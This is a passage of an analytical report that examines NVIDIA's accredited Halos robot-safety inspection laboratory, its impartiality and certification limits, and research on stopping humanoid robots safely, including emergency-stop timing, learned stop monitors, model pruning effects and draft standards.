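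The company takes these documents to a certification body. NVIDIA names six: TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, SGS, exida, CertX and UL Solutions. The body the company chooses has to assess the whole robot, including parts unrelated to Halos, such as the brakes.

The report is more useful to a buyer than the certificate. A certificate may leave out the results if they are available on request and traceable to the report, according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide to the newest edition of the standard by NATA, Australia's accreditor. A certificate could therefore identify the robot and state that it conforms without showing what the inspectors looked at.

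### Does anyone test a robot?

NVIDIA's inspectors review designs and documents. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) for NVIDIA lists "review of documentation" as the method for every type of inspection. The accredited procedure does not include testing a physical robot. A robot maker can submit its own test results, which the inspectors review as documents.

A document review can find serious mistakes. An inspector who knows the Thor chip might see that the robot ignores one of the chip's error signals or runs its self-tests too rarely. But the inspector won't see that a factory worker connected the microcontroller to the wrong pin, because the circuit diagram will still be correct. The inspector also won't discover that the robot needs an extra 30 centimeters to stop on a dusty floor unless the maker has tested it there.

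The accuracy of the evidence is crucial because nearly all of it comes from the company under inspection. Under NATA's guide, inspectors must verify information from clients as thoroughly as its intended use requires. For an emergency-stop test, that could mean asking for the raw measurements and the software version as well as the summary.

For robots, ANAB names NVIDIA's application note on using IGX in safety systems as the document inspectors check the robot maker's documents against. NVIDIA based the note on the published standards. An inspection therefore establishes that a robot maker followed NVIDIA's interpretation of IEC 61508, not necessarily that the robot meets IEC 61508. The note is confidential, so a buyer who sees the certificate cannot look up the requirements behind it.

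### The robotics standards in the accreditation

When the laboratory launched in January 2025, NVIDIA listed standards and regulations for vehicles and a general technical report on AI and functional safety. ANAB added four standards for robots and other machines that June. The table combines the laboratory's formal scope with the applications in the announcement by ANAB (2025).

| Standard | Subject | Applications |
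|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, parts 1 to 7 | Electronic safety systems in general | Factory automation, mobile robots, forklifts and cranes, humanoids, coordination of several machines, surgery, farm machines |
| ISO 13849, parts 1 and 2 | Safety-related control systems in machinery | Factory automation, mobile robots, forklifts and cranes, farm machines |
| ISO 25119, parts 1 to 4 | Safety-related control systems in tractors and forestry machines | Farm machines |
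| ISO 18497, parts 1 to 4 | Partly and fully autonomous farm machines | Farm machines |

ANAB's announcement lists only IEC 61508 for humanoids, but NVIDIA plans to inspect Agility's Digit against ISO 13849 as well. The formal scope appears to allow this, because it doesn't limit either standard to particular kinds of robot.

The scope has larger gaps. It includes ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though nothing has failed, but ANAB lists that standard only for DRIVE, NVIDIA's vehicle platform. A humanoid that steps toward a coworker its model didn't recognize presents the same kind of hazard. The AI entry is not limited to DRIVE. It contains ISO/PAS 8800, which is for road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, which ANAB marks as informative. The inspectors therefore have guidance for a robot's AI but no binding requirements written for robots.

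NVIDIA said in June 2026 that the laboratory would help check Digit's protection against attackers, but the cybersecurity requirements in ANAB's June 2025 scope are all for vehicles. Unless ANAB has since widened the scope, the laboratory's accreditation also doesn't cover robot cybersecurity, though NVIDIA can still review it.

ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, is also missing. A company selling robot arms to factories would need to show conformity with it separately.

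### Impartial, but not independent

ISO/IEC 17020 distinguishes impartiality from independence. An impartial inspector judges the evidence objectively, and an independent inspector has no conflicting ties to the product. An NVIDIA employee may judge a customer's robot fairly but still depends on NVIDIA for a salary.

ANAB accredited NVIDIA under the 2012 edition, which sorts inspection bodies into three types by independence. PJLA, another American accreditor, describes the types for its assessors in *ISO/IEC 17020:2012-Inspection Body Working Document* (2016). Type A is for third parties, which have no stake in the product. Type B is for a separate department that inspects only for its own parent company. A Type C body can belong to a company that designs or supplies the items it inspects, and it can also inspect for outside customers. It must be identifiable within the company but need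 not be a separate department.

ANAB classifies NVIDIA as a "Type C (second party) body", meaning an inspector with an interest in the product. NVIDIA would be unlikely to qualify as Type A while it sells the computer inside the robot, and Type B would not allow it to inspect for other companies.

ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from the international association of accreditors, holds Type C bodies to the same competence and impartiality requirements as Type A bodies. The laboratory must identify threats to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them. It may not pay inspectors in a way that influences their results, such as a bonus for each certificate.

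Before accrediting a laboratory, ANAB reviews its documents, assesses it and requires corrections where necessary. In a June statement, ANAB (2026) said that accreditation independently verifies the program's "competence, consistency, and impartiality". This judgment applies to the laboratory and its procedures, and does not mean that ANAB has reviewed every robot NVIDIA inspects.

NVIDIA's publicity describes the work more loosely. In 2025 Riccardo Mariani, its vice president of industry safety, called it "rigorous, independent evaluation". The evaluation isn't independent of NVIDIA, but it is independent of the robot maker, which helps a small company that has nobody else to review its design.

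The edition of ISO/IEC 17020 published on March 27, 2026 reduces the categories of inspection body to two, Type A and "non-A". UKAS, the British accreditor, gives inspection bodies three years to move to it, according to its page *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. A company with a non-A laboratory must separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities, and the same person normally may not both design and inspect an item. If the item is a customer's robot, this rule would exclude an NVIDIA engineer who had helped design the robot, but it might not exclude one who had designed the Thor chip inside it. NVIDIA's accreditation expires on January 2, 2027, so the company has to renew it before the transition period ends.

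### Forty-three members, but how many certificates?

In June 2026, NVIDIA counted 43 members of the laboratory: 16 in vehicles, 23 in robotics and four in both. Companies become members before NVIDIA has inspected anything, so these figures don't show how many have passed an inspection. Many members, including chip manufacturers, sensor companies and consultants, don't make robots.

The motion-control company Novanta announced in March 2026 that it had joined the laboratory and "will work with NVIDIA" to check that its products fit the safety requirements of NVIDIA's platforms. It reported no completed inspection. Digital Engineering 24/7's *NEXCOM Joins NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2025) used stronger language, calling NEXCOM a "certified member" when its robotics subsidiary joined. NEXCOM had safety-certified motion modules, rated SIL 2 and performance level d, but the article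 doesn't attribute those ratings to NVIDIA's laboratory.

| What a company can announce | What has happened |
|---|---|
| It has joined the laboratory | It has agreed to take part |
| It has an inspection report | NVIDIA has reviewed its documents and recorded the findings |
| It has an inspection certificate | NVIDIA has found that the product meets the requirements it inspected |
| It has third-party certification | An outside body has assessed the product against a standard, within a stated scope |

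NVIDIA publishes the number of members, but its page about the laboratory gives no number of certificates, names no robot product that has passed, and links to no inspection reports. The number of certified robotics products is therefore unknown and could be zero, and the membership count is not evidence that the laboratory has made any robot safer. A low number of certified products would be understandable, since Halos for Robotics had been on the market for less than six months by December 2026 and a careful inspection takes time.

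The reports may stay private for a legitimate reason. ISO/IEC 17020 treats information from an inspection as confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release, and a report could reveal a robot maker's circuit designs. NVIDIA could still ask companies that want to advertise a certificate to agree to a public entry listing the product, software version, requirements and date, so that buyers could see what NVIDIA had inspected without seeing the design.

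### The "Halos Certified" label

NVIDIA lets products that pass the inspection carry the label "Halos Certified". In March 2026, NVIDIA wrote that these products meet "the highest standards for safety, cybersecurity, and AI integrity". It later described the label more modestly, as the result of a review of a product's design and supporting documents. NVIDIA now adds that the label covers only the product and requirements inspected, and that certification by an outside body is a separate assessment.

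Few people who see the label on a robot will read the new explanation, though it is accurate. A warehouse manager would reasonably take "certified" to mean that an independent body had approved the whole machine. "Halos integration inspected" would be much clearer, though less impressive.

The label also has a commercial purpose. NVIDIA promotes it as a sign that a product will be easier to integrate with its platforms, so every certified sensor or controller makes those platforms more attractive. On a regional page from November 2026, NVIDIA says the laboratory "conducts impartial assessments" and operates the Halos Certified program. PJLA's checklist reproduces a note from the standard that names marketing, "including branding", as a possible threat to impartiality. The standard doesn't forbid the arrangement, but NVIDIA has to manage the risk.

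### What NVIDIA gains from a favorable result

NVIDIA makes money when a robot maker chooses IGX Thor. If the laboratory rejects the robot, the maker may delay its launch, order fewer computers or switch to a competitor. Even an honest inspector may accept a weaker explanation than usual when an open point is borderline and the customer is important.

The conflict is greater when the fault is NVIDIA's. Suppose a customer's tests show that the Thor chip sometimes takes 80 milliseconds to report an error, while NVIDIA promises 20 in its documents. An outside inspector would have no reason to hide the difference, but an NVIDIA inspector would have to report a defect in a colleague's work, and the company might then have to warn every other customer.

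NVIDIA also has a strong reason to be strict. An injury caused by a "Halos Certified" robot would damage the platform's reputation, which would hurt NVIDIA far more than losing one sale. The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 also requires an inspection body to analyze its potential liabilities and hold enough insurance or reserves to cover them. These pressures work best against obvious negligence and are weaker when a flaw might take years to injure anyone, because the sale brings in money immediately.

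Accreditation is the usual answer to the conflict. Doug Leonard, ANAB's executive director, argues that safety evaluations carry weight only if the evaluators can demonstrate "competence and impartiality against recognized standards". Accreditation makes favoritism harder because an outsider can examine the laboratory's records, pay rules and handling of complaints. But ILAC cautions in its guidance that having integrity policies may not mean that inspectors have integrity. NVIDIA also still writes the requirements under accreditation, so an inspector can apply the application note fairly and still miss a hazard that the note omits.

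NVIDIA can also argue that nobody knows its chip better. ILAC accepts a version of this argument and recommends Type C as an alternative in fields where most potential inspectors already work with the products. The argument is convincing for integration, because an outside assessor might need weeks to understand how the chip's 22,000 safety mechanisms report errors, while NVIDIA's staff can ask the designers.

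It is much less convincing for the rest of the robot. ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspectors to understand, as far as the inspection demands, how people use the product and what defects can occur in use. NVIDIA has no experience selling and maintaining humanoids. Even with the chip, familiarity can be a drawback, because an inspector who shares the designers' assumptions may not question them.

### How much can an outside certifier skip?

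NVIDIA doesn't make the final decision, which is the best reply to concerns about its conflict of interest. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, Advancing Independent Assurance* (2026) describes the inspection as "a foundation for future certification activities". A certifier can reject a robot that NVIDIA has passed. The protection this gives depends on how much of NVIDIA's work the certifier rechecks.

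NVIDIA says that its six certification bodies all recognize the laboratory as part of their process, but doesn't explain what this recognition allows them to skip. It tells robot makers that they needn't reevaluate the platform from scratch, because both the Halos elements and their integration are "preassessed". TÜV Rheinland has assessed the platform and reportedly certified IGX Thor, so a certifier can use an outside body's findings for whatever that certificate covers. But NVIDIA itself does the earlier assessment of the integration into a particular robot.

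ISO/IEC 17065 allows a certifier to use evaluation results from before the customer applied for certification. The certifier must take responsibility for those results and satisfy itself that whoever produced them was competent. NVIDIA's accreditation is good evidence of competence for work within its scope, so a certifier doesn't have to repeat every check. The certifier would need other grounds to trust a review of a robot's cybersecurity, which ANAB's June 2025 scope doesn't include.

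A certifier that rechecked only a small sample of NVIDIA's inspections would give limited protection. Suppose NVIDIA's checklist has 200 items and its inspectors wrongly pass four of them. A certifier that rechecks 20 items at random has about a 35% chance of including at least one of the four. If it rechecks 100, the chance rises to 94%. A good certifier would do better by concentrating on the items whose failure is most likely to injure someone, such as the link between the microcontroller and the motors.

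Certifiers face commercial pressure to do fewer checks. NVIDIA advertises large savings in time and cost, without giving a figure, and a robot maker can choose among the six certifiers. A certifier that accepts more of NVIDIA's findings can offer a faster and cheaper service. Some certifiers also have closer ties to the program. SGS announced that its CertX brand had joined the laboratory's ecosystem, initially for self-driving vehicles. Certifiers often work with suppliers to learn a new technology, so membership doesn't show that CertX would be lenient. Accreditation and liability also give certifiers reasons to be careful.

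A buyer can find out how independent the final decision was by asking the certifier which of NVIDIA's findings it accepted, which it rechecked, and whether it ran its own tests on the robot.

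## Experiments on humanoids: the problem of stopping a robot that must balance

Before a certifier can judge a humanoid's emergency stop, someone has to define a successful stop. For most machines, a successful stop means the power is off and nothing moves. A two-legged humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it collapses when its motors lose power.

### Three ways to stop a machine

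EN 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Effect on a walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | It falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then cut | It must reach a posture it can hold without power |
| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | It stands only while its balance controller works |

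Category 0 suits an ordinary robot arm because brakes lock the joints when the power goes off, which keeps the arm safe even if its computer crashes. But a humanoid whose joints locked in mid-stride would fall over. If a robot 1.7 meters tall fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 meters per second. With limp joints it would crumple and probably land more slowly, but it could still injure someone beside it.

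Machine-safety standards assume a fail-passive machine, but a humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill that requires power, sensors and working software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the fail-passive gap.

Agility gave an earlier version of Digit a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Digit 5, which Agility introduced in September 2026, can avoid a person, stand still or sit down. Sitting down makes sense because a low resting posture can be stable without power. Once seated, the robot could be fail-passive like an ordinary machine, but it needs its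 balance controller to sit down safely.

### Stopping in the middle of a step

A walking robot can't freeze whenever it likes. In a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on a stick, it comes to rest only if it puts a foot at the "capture point", which lies ahead of its center of mass by a distance of

d = v × √(h/g)

Here v is the walking speed, h the height of the center of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a center of mass 0.7 meters high and a speed of 1 meter per second, the distance is 27 centimeters. If the stop command arrives while that foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first, which may bring it closer to the person it is stopping for.

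A faster stop is safer for most machines, but a humanoid that brakes too hard can lose its balance, so its designer has to find the fastest stop from which it can still recover. Ding and colleagues point out that the safety distance has to allow for the slowest stop, which occurs when the robot has only one foot on the ground.

### A humanoid behind a light curtain

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell to find out how much of a humanoid's emergency stop can be rated with existing methods. The cell measured 3 by 1.5 meters. A conveyor closed off most of its edge, and a light curtain guarded the open side. Inside, a Unitree G1 humanoid walked between two stations, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube.

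When someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a Siemens safety controller sends a stop message by radio, using the PROFIsafe protocol. Software on the robot's onboard computer receives the message and signals the balance controller to bring the robot to a standstill. If the radio link fails, a watchdog timer runs out and the robot also stops. It can't start again until an operator resets the system.

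For comparison, the researchers used a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop on an ordinary machine. The table gives its dangerous failures per billion hours, calculated under two machinery standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. IEC 62061 uses SIL ratings, and the limit for SIL 3 is 100 dangerous failures per billion hours.

| Part of the chain | Reference, ISO 13849 | Reference, IEC 62061 | Same part in the humanoid cell |
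|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.906 | 0.119 | Engineers can calculate a rate |
| Evaluation by the safety controller | 5.00 | 5.00 | Engineers can calculate a rate |
| Reaction | 1.45 | 7.30 | No established rate |
| Total | 7.35 | 12.4 | No established rate |

The reference design cuts the power with two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches. Manufacturers know how many times these can operate before wearing out, and the safety controller checks that both have opened. In the humanoid cell, the robot's balance controller replaces the contactors, and nobody has established how often it fails. The chain can therefore be rated up to the stop command but not through the robot's response. These figures are for the reference design, and the researchers still have to calculate rates for the devices in their own cell.

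Siemens sells the safety controller, radio equipment and emergency-stop button used here, so it benefits from the conclusion that established safety equipment works and the unsolved problem is in the robot. The conclusion is still convincing, because a failure rate for the contactors doesn't apply to a robot that has none. The researchers also don't claim a safety rating for the complete system.

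The paper tentatively compares the G1's stop to Category 1. The stop seems closer to Category 2, since the robot keeps using power to stand after stopping.

### How long the stop takes

The researchers combined data-sheet values, controller settings and measurements into a timing budget.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
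| The safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| The radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms if the watchdog has to act |
| The robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| The robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The slowest values add up to about 1.1 seconds with the normal radio delay, or 1.27 seconds if the watchdog has to act. The robot's response accounts for about 90% of the shorter total, so a faster light curtain would hardly help.

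For the distance the robot covers toward a person, the researchers give a formula but no measured result:

distance = walking speed × total response time + braking distance

At 0.5 meters per second, with even braking over the last second, this comes to 0.56 + 0.25 = 0.81 meters. The estimate is cautious because the response time already includes the braking. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 1.8 meters in the same 1.1 seconds, so the light curtain would have to be about 2.6 meters from the nearest place the robot works. That is more than the cell's shorter side, so the curtain might have to stand well outside the cell. If the robot could also fall toward the person, the designer would have to add roughly its height, about 1.3 meters for a G1.

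So far, the researchers have reported repeated stop trials only for a lost radio link. They interrupted communication in four ways, including switching off the access point and disconnecting an antenna, and tried each three times. In all 12 trials, the G1 reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. The result is encouraging, but a robot that falls in 22% of its stops would still have a 5% chance of completing 12 trials without a fall. The slowest trial also took longer than the 1.1-second total. The researchers have left fully measuring the stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

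### What would change if the robot carried IGX Thor?

The G1's onboard computer has no safety rating, so even the software that receives the stop message can't count as part of a safety-rated chain. IGX Thor could solve this part of the problem because its safety island, which NVIDIA rates as compatible with SIL 3, could check the stop message and monitor the balance controller's heartbeat. An assessor could then calculate a failure rate for receiving the command and passing it on.

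A missing heartbeat is harder to handle on a humanoid than on a wheeled robot because the island can't simply cut the power. Another processor has to take over balancing almost immediately, and the island itself might be fast enough. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a walking controller on a real G1. The controller has about 413,000 weights, judging by the size of its layers, and runs 50 times a second. That requires about 21 million multiplications a second, a small load for the island, which is rated at 12,000 DMIPS. A heavier robot carrying loads might need a larger controller, and its maker would also have to connect the balance sensors and motors to the island.

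As with GR00T, a safety rating covers faults in the computer but not the commands the controller gives. A controller trained to walk on dry concrete might misplace a foot on a wet floor. If a robot makes one protective stop per hour and falls in one of every 10,000 stops, it will fall 100 times per million hours, even if its computer never fails. By the same calculation as for failure-free hours, its maker would need about three million stops without a fall to show with 95% confidence that it falls in no more than one stop in a million.

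The motors, battery and balance sensors also remain outside the computer's rating. IGX Thor would therefore extend the rated part of the chain, which now ends at the safety controller's outgoing message, as far as the balance controller's input. Tangermann describes the computer's job in Digit 5 as watching for people. That could make the robot better at deciding when to stop, but it isn't evidence that the stop will succeed.

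### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

One way to reduce the remaining risk is to check continuously whether the robot could stop safely from its current position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this for a G1. The robot took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. Siemens partly funded the work, and three of the researchers also worked on the light-curtain study.

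The researchers recorded the robot's movements and copied individual moments into a simulator. From each moment, they started a stop controller meant to bring the robot upright, with both feet on the ground and its arms in a standard position. If the robot got there without falling or hitting anything, they labeled the moment safe to stop from. The network learned to predict this label. If it predicts that a stop would soon fail, it can trigger the stop early, while the robot can still complete it.

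Most moments in a task are easy to stop from, and training on them improves the network little. The researchers therefore took more examples from the parts of the task where the network made mistakes. After 17 rounds, with 7,339 simulated examples, the network recognized 87.9% of the unsafe moments. With almost the same number of evenly spaced examples, it recognized 78.3%.

On five new recordings from a real G1, the network recognized 94.1% of unsafe moments and gave false alarms in 30.0% of safe ones. As in the training data, the researchers determined which moments were safe by simulating the stop, so a mistake in the simulator could affect both the training and the test.

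Most of the unsafe moments in the simulated tests involved the robot's upper body hitting something while its feet stayed still, so the results are better evidence about stopping with outstretched arms than about falling in mid-stride. When the researchers extended the simulated friction range to include floors with more grip, the share of unsafe moments the network recognized fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. On such floors, the feet can't slip slightly as the robot brakes, so it is more likely to tip over.

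### Learned safety estimates

Chen and colleagues studied a more general estimate, which predicts the worst thing that will happen if the robot carries on as it is. They gave each moment a danger score that rises above zero when the robot tilts too far or a ball hits it. The safety value V is the highest score from now on:

V(now) = the larger of the current score and V(next moment)

A common way to learn V compares each moment only with the next. Information about a fall then spreads backward one step at a time, so at 50 steps per second it must pass through 100 steps to give a two-second warning. The new method takes the highest score over a random number of future steps, about 100 on average in its main setting. Sometimes it also includes its existing estimate for the last of those steps.

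The researchers trained the estimates in simulation. For the test on a real G1, they pushed the robot or threw balls at it, then applied the estimates to the recordings. The table shows how often the estimates indicated that a situation was safe when a violation followed.

| Test | Simulated G1 | Real G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | 0.21% | 20.3% |
| Walking on rough ground | 6.5% | Not tested |
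| Avoiding balls | 6.1% | 30.5% |

The older one-step method did much worse on the real robot, with error rates of 45% and 72%. But the new method's error rate on flat ground was still almost 100 times higher on the real robot than in simulation. The comparison isn't exact because the simulated robot had 37 powered joints and the real one had 29. The researchers suggest that noisy sensor readings make long-range predictions less reliable.

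The number of real trials is not given, and the estimates did not control the robot. In the ball test, a motion-capture system tracked the robot and the ball. Most warehouses could not track every person and object this way. The estimates may help engineers train safer controllers, but a robot that relied on them to protect people would miss far too many dangers.

### Why 99% accuracy is not SIL 2

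Sun and colleagues made the stronger claim that more than 99% accuracy meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2. They could adjust how cautious their monitor was, and at the most cautious setting in their table it detected 99.38% of unsafe moments in simulation.

For a safety function needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 allows up to one failure in 100 uses at SIL 2. A humanoid's monitor runs continuously, so the SIL 2 limit is instead one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot had one unsafe moment per hour and the monitor missed 0.62% of them, it would miss 6,200 per million hours. Many of those misses would hurt nobody, but the rate would still be thousands of times the limit.

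A learned monitor's measured accuracy also depends on the test. A monitor that is 99% accurate on one task in one simulated room may not be as accurate on a different floor or with a heavier load. A contactor's failure rate also applies only under certain conditions, but engineers can list those conditions and check that the contactor stays within them. Listing everything that might cause a learned monitor to make errors is much harder. The monitor may also use the same sensors as the balance controller, so one bad reading could affect both.

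At its most cautious setting, the monitor flagged 38% of the safe moments as unsafe. A robot that stopped at every warning would get little done, and its owner might be tempted to switch the monitor off. Five months later, Ding and colleagues took the more careful and more persuasive view that such a monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't provide a failure rate that an assessor can certify. A learned monitor is useful as an additional layer, for example to slow the robot before it reaches a position where it can't stop.

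### Smaller models can make more dangerous movements

How often a robot needs its emergency stop depends partly on the model that chooses its movements. Some of these models are too large for a small onboard computer. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to save memory and time. They mostly removed two of every four weights, a pattern that NVIDIA's processors can speed up. The robot models failed badly, although language models usually still work well after such pruning.

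The researchers also developed a repair that requires no retraining. They subtract the pruned weights from the originals, keep the most important patterns in the difference and add these back while the model runs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, pruning removes about 8.4 million of 16.8 million weights. A correction with 500 patterns adds back 4.1 million numbers, so the layer still needs less storage than it did before pruning.

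| Test | Result | Original | Pruned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects in simulation, average of two models | Success | 76% | 17.5% | 40.4% |
| | Unsafe runs, compared with the original | – | +8.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Navigation in simulation | Success | 43% | 0% | 44% |
| | Unsafe runs | 23% | 46% | 19% |
| GR00T N1.7 on a real G1 | Success | 90% | 0% | 60% |

The last test is the most relevant to NVIDIA's customers. The G1 had to pick up an apple and put it in a bin, with ten trials for each version of the model. With the pruned model, nine of the ten trials were unsafe because the robot hit itself or the table, moved its hand past the table's edge, or did more than one of these. The researchers report that the repair fully restored safety. But even with no unsafe runs in ten trials, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

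"Unsafe" in this study means collisions, joints close to their limits, objects moving too fast, or the robot leaving its permitted area. No test put a person near the robot. The original models were not reliably safe by this measure either. One of them, OpenVLA, was unsafe in a third of its trials on one set of simulated tasks.

Companies have an incentive to prune because it makes models respond faster. On Jetson Thor, pruning cut OpenVLA's response time from 797 milliseconds to 434, and the repaired versions took 454 or 537. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers is a less disruptive way to save memory. It lowered OpenVLA's success rate only slightly, from 85.2% to 84.8%, but that comparison did not measure unsafe actions.

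A safety-rated computer would run a badly pruned model without detecting any fault. A stop monitor might not help either, because it was trained on the original model's movements, and the pruned model twisted the G1's arms into unnatural positions. A company that shrinks its model therefore has to repeat its safety tests, including those for emergency stops.

### A standard still in draft

ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must balance. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility helped start the work by proposing such a standard. The formal proposal was open for British comments until April 12, 2025, according to MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*. By June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation. A committee draft normally still has to go through a wider vote before publication, and its requirements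 can change.

The standard will cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include robots with two or four legs and those that balance on wheels. ISO intends the standard to address all significant hazards during intended use and foreseeable misuse. A separate Part 2 will cover how companies integrate the robots into their workplaces. ISO's draft for other industrial mobile robots excludes balancing robots, so a humanoid maker can't use it instead.

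The standard's planned scope is limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home. It also excludes robots that a person steers continuously by remote control, which some companies use to collect training data. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version of the standard as a project that began in January 2026.

A published standard could specify which safe states are acceptable and what evidence makers need for a balance controller. Assessors would then have common requirements instead of adapting rules written for machines that are safe when their power is cut. Makers would still have to produce the evidence, and the experiments so far show that little of it exists.

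China will have national humanoid standards sooner, with six taking effect on April 1, 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They mostly concern abilities such as walking and grasping, but also recommend a top speed of 0.5 meters per second near people. In the simple model above, halving the speed from 1 meter per second shortens the recovery step from 27 centimeters to 13. The standards also require the robot to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, so a computer that pauses for a fraction of a second would miss several balance corrections.

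## Adoption by robot makers and NVIDIA's power to set safety practice

Until ISO publishes its standard for balancing robots, each humanoid maker has to design its own safety system and persuade customers and assessors to accept it. NVIDIA wants Halos to replace these separate efforts. In its technical post on the launch, NVIDIA presented Agility's decision to use the platform as a sign that the industry is "ready to move beyond ad hoc safety implementations". One customer is weak evidence for that claim, especially since, according to the financial news service ION Analytics, NVIDIA is also an investor in Agility.

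### Who uses Halos and who only uses NVIDIA's other products

NVIDIA may name a company in its announcements because the company has bought a computer, trained a robot in a simulator, joined the inspection laboratory or built Halos into a robot. The platform protects people near a robot only if the company has built Halos into that robot.

| Company | Chips, models and simulators | Halos | Stage of the Halos work |
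|---|---|---|---|
| Agility | Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, to train Digit | IGX Thor and Halos Core, to detect people; laboratory member | Integration into Digit 5 |
| Boston Dynamics | Jetson Thor in its humanoid, Atlas | Laboratory member; joint work on safety design | Use in a working robot not established |
| Agile Robots | GR00T and Jetson Thor in Agile ONE SN | Planned | Robot due in early 2027 |
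| KION | Simulation software | Worksite-camera design; laboratory member | Application in development |
| LG | GR00T in a factory humanoid | Not established | Not established |
| Figure | Jetson Thor | Not established | Not established |

Boston Dynamics' own statements don't confirm reports that it has integrated Halos. In a press release, the company wrote that Atlas uses Jetson Thor and that it was working with NVIDIA on functional safety and security architectures. That is a design collaboration, and Jetson Thor doesn't come with functional-safety support. When it announced the product version of Atlas, Boston Dynamics listed human detection and "fenceless guarding" among the safety features. These features are important for protecting people nearby because Atlas can lift 50 kilograms and reach 2.3 meters. They could come from Boston Dynamics' own engineers, from a supplier of safety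 scanners or from Halos.

Atlas also shows that a robot maker can combine suppliers. According to Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* page, the company agreed in January 2026 to use Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, which compete with GR00T. Figure runs its own robot software, Helix, which Rojas describes as a rival to NVIDIA's. LG, by contrast, uses GR00T, but GR00T is not part of Halos.

Agile Robots, based in Munich, has announced the clearest plan to adopt Halos after Agility's. Rojas reports that its Agile ONE SN humanoid uses GR00T and Jetson Thor and will add Halos later. Since Halos for Robotics runs on IGX Thor, the company will presumably have to replace the Jetson Thor module or add a second computer.

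Other European firms use NVIDIA's development tools. ABB Robotics is connecting NVIDIA's simulation software to its own so that customers can try out a robot system before installing it. Sereact trains its goods-handling software with GR00T and runs it on Universal Robots arms. These projects show how widely NVIDIA's tools are used, but they aren't evidence that the companies use Halos.

### Digit's safety systems before Halos

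Agility Robotics had been adding safety equipment to Digit for years before NVIDIA launched Halos for robots. According to Agility's *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop, so a person had to notice the danger and press a button. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall if it lost contact with the controller.

Agility Robotics later added a safety programmable logic controller (PLC), a small dedicated industrial computer, to the robot. The PLC can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. The company announced the PLC in March 2025, together with the Category 1 stop and a safety protocol for the robot's internal network.

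Even with this equipment, every Digit at a customer's site worked behind physical barriers when Agility Robotics described its safety work in 2026. In the standard company description included in the announcement of its planned stock-market listing, Agility wrote that its humanoids "operate alongside teams" in warehouses and factories, which is easy to misread as meaning that no barrier separates the robots from workers.

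Agility wants to remove the barriers with Digit 5, which will use IGX Thor to run the software that detects people. The company calls its goal "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot works in the same space as people but keeps a safe distance. This is more modest than the close teamwork described in much of the launch coverage, such as Quartz's mention of robots that pass tools to workers or help them carry a load. A robot that keeps its distance still follows the old rule of slowing or stopping when someone approaches, but without a fence.

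Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, set early 2027 as the target for full commercial availability, according to OODAloop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. Until then, most experience with Digit comes from robots that don't use Halos. NVIDIA wrote in its launch announcement that Agility was using Halos to build safety into humanoids working for Amazon, GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian subsidiary, so a reader could easily conclude that the robots already at those sites ran Halos.

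### Why a good work record is weak evidence of safety

Digit has moved enough plastic totes in warehouses to show that customers can get useful work from it. It works behind barriers meant to stop people from stepping in front of it, so the tote count doesn't show how it would behave if someone did.

Even a year without injuries would be weak evidence that the robots are safe near people. Suppose 100 robots behind barriers each work 4,000 hours without hurting anyone. If people are within the robots' reach only 0.1% of the time, just 400 of the fleet's 400,000 hours are relevant. By the rule used earlier for failure-free tests, the true rate could be as high as one injury per 133 hours near people, at 95% confidence. If a gate switch stops the robot whenever someone enters, the fleet has no experience of moving near people.

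Agility's safety article gives no count of injuries, falls or protective stops. Once Digit 5 is working without barriers, the most useful figures would be how many hours it works near people, how often it fails to detect someone, and how many protective stops end in a fall. Customers would also need to know how many stops were needless, because a warehouse manager who loses an hour a day to false alarms will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive.

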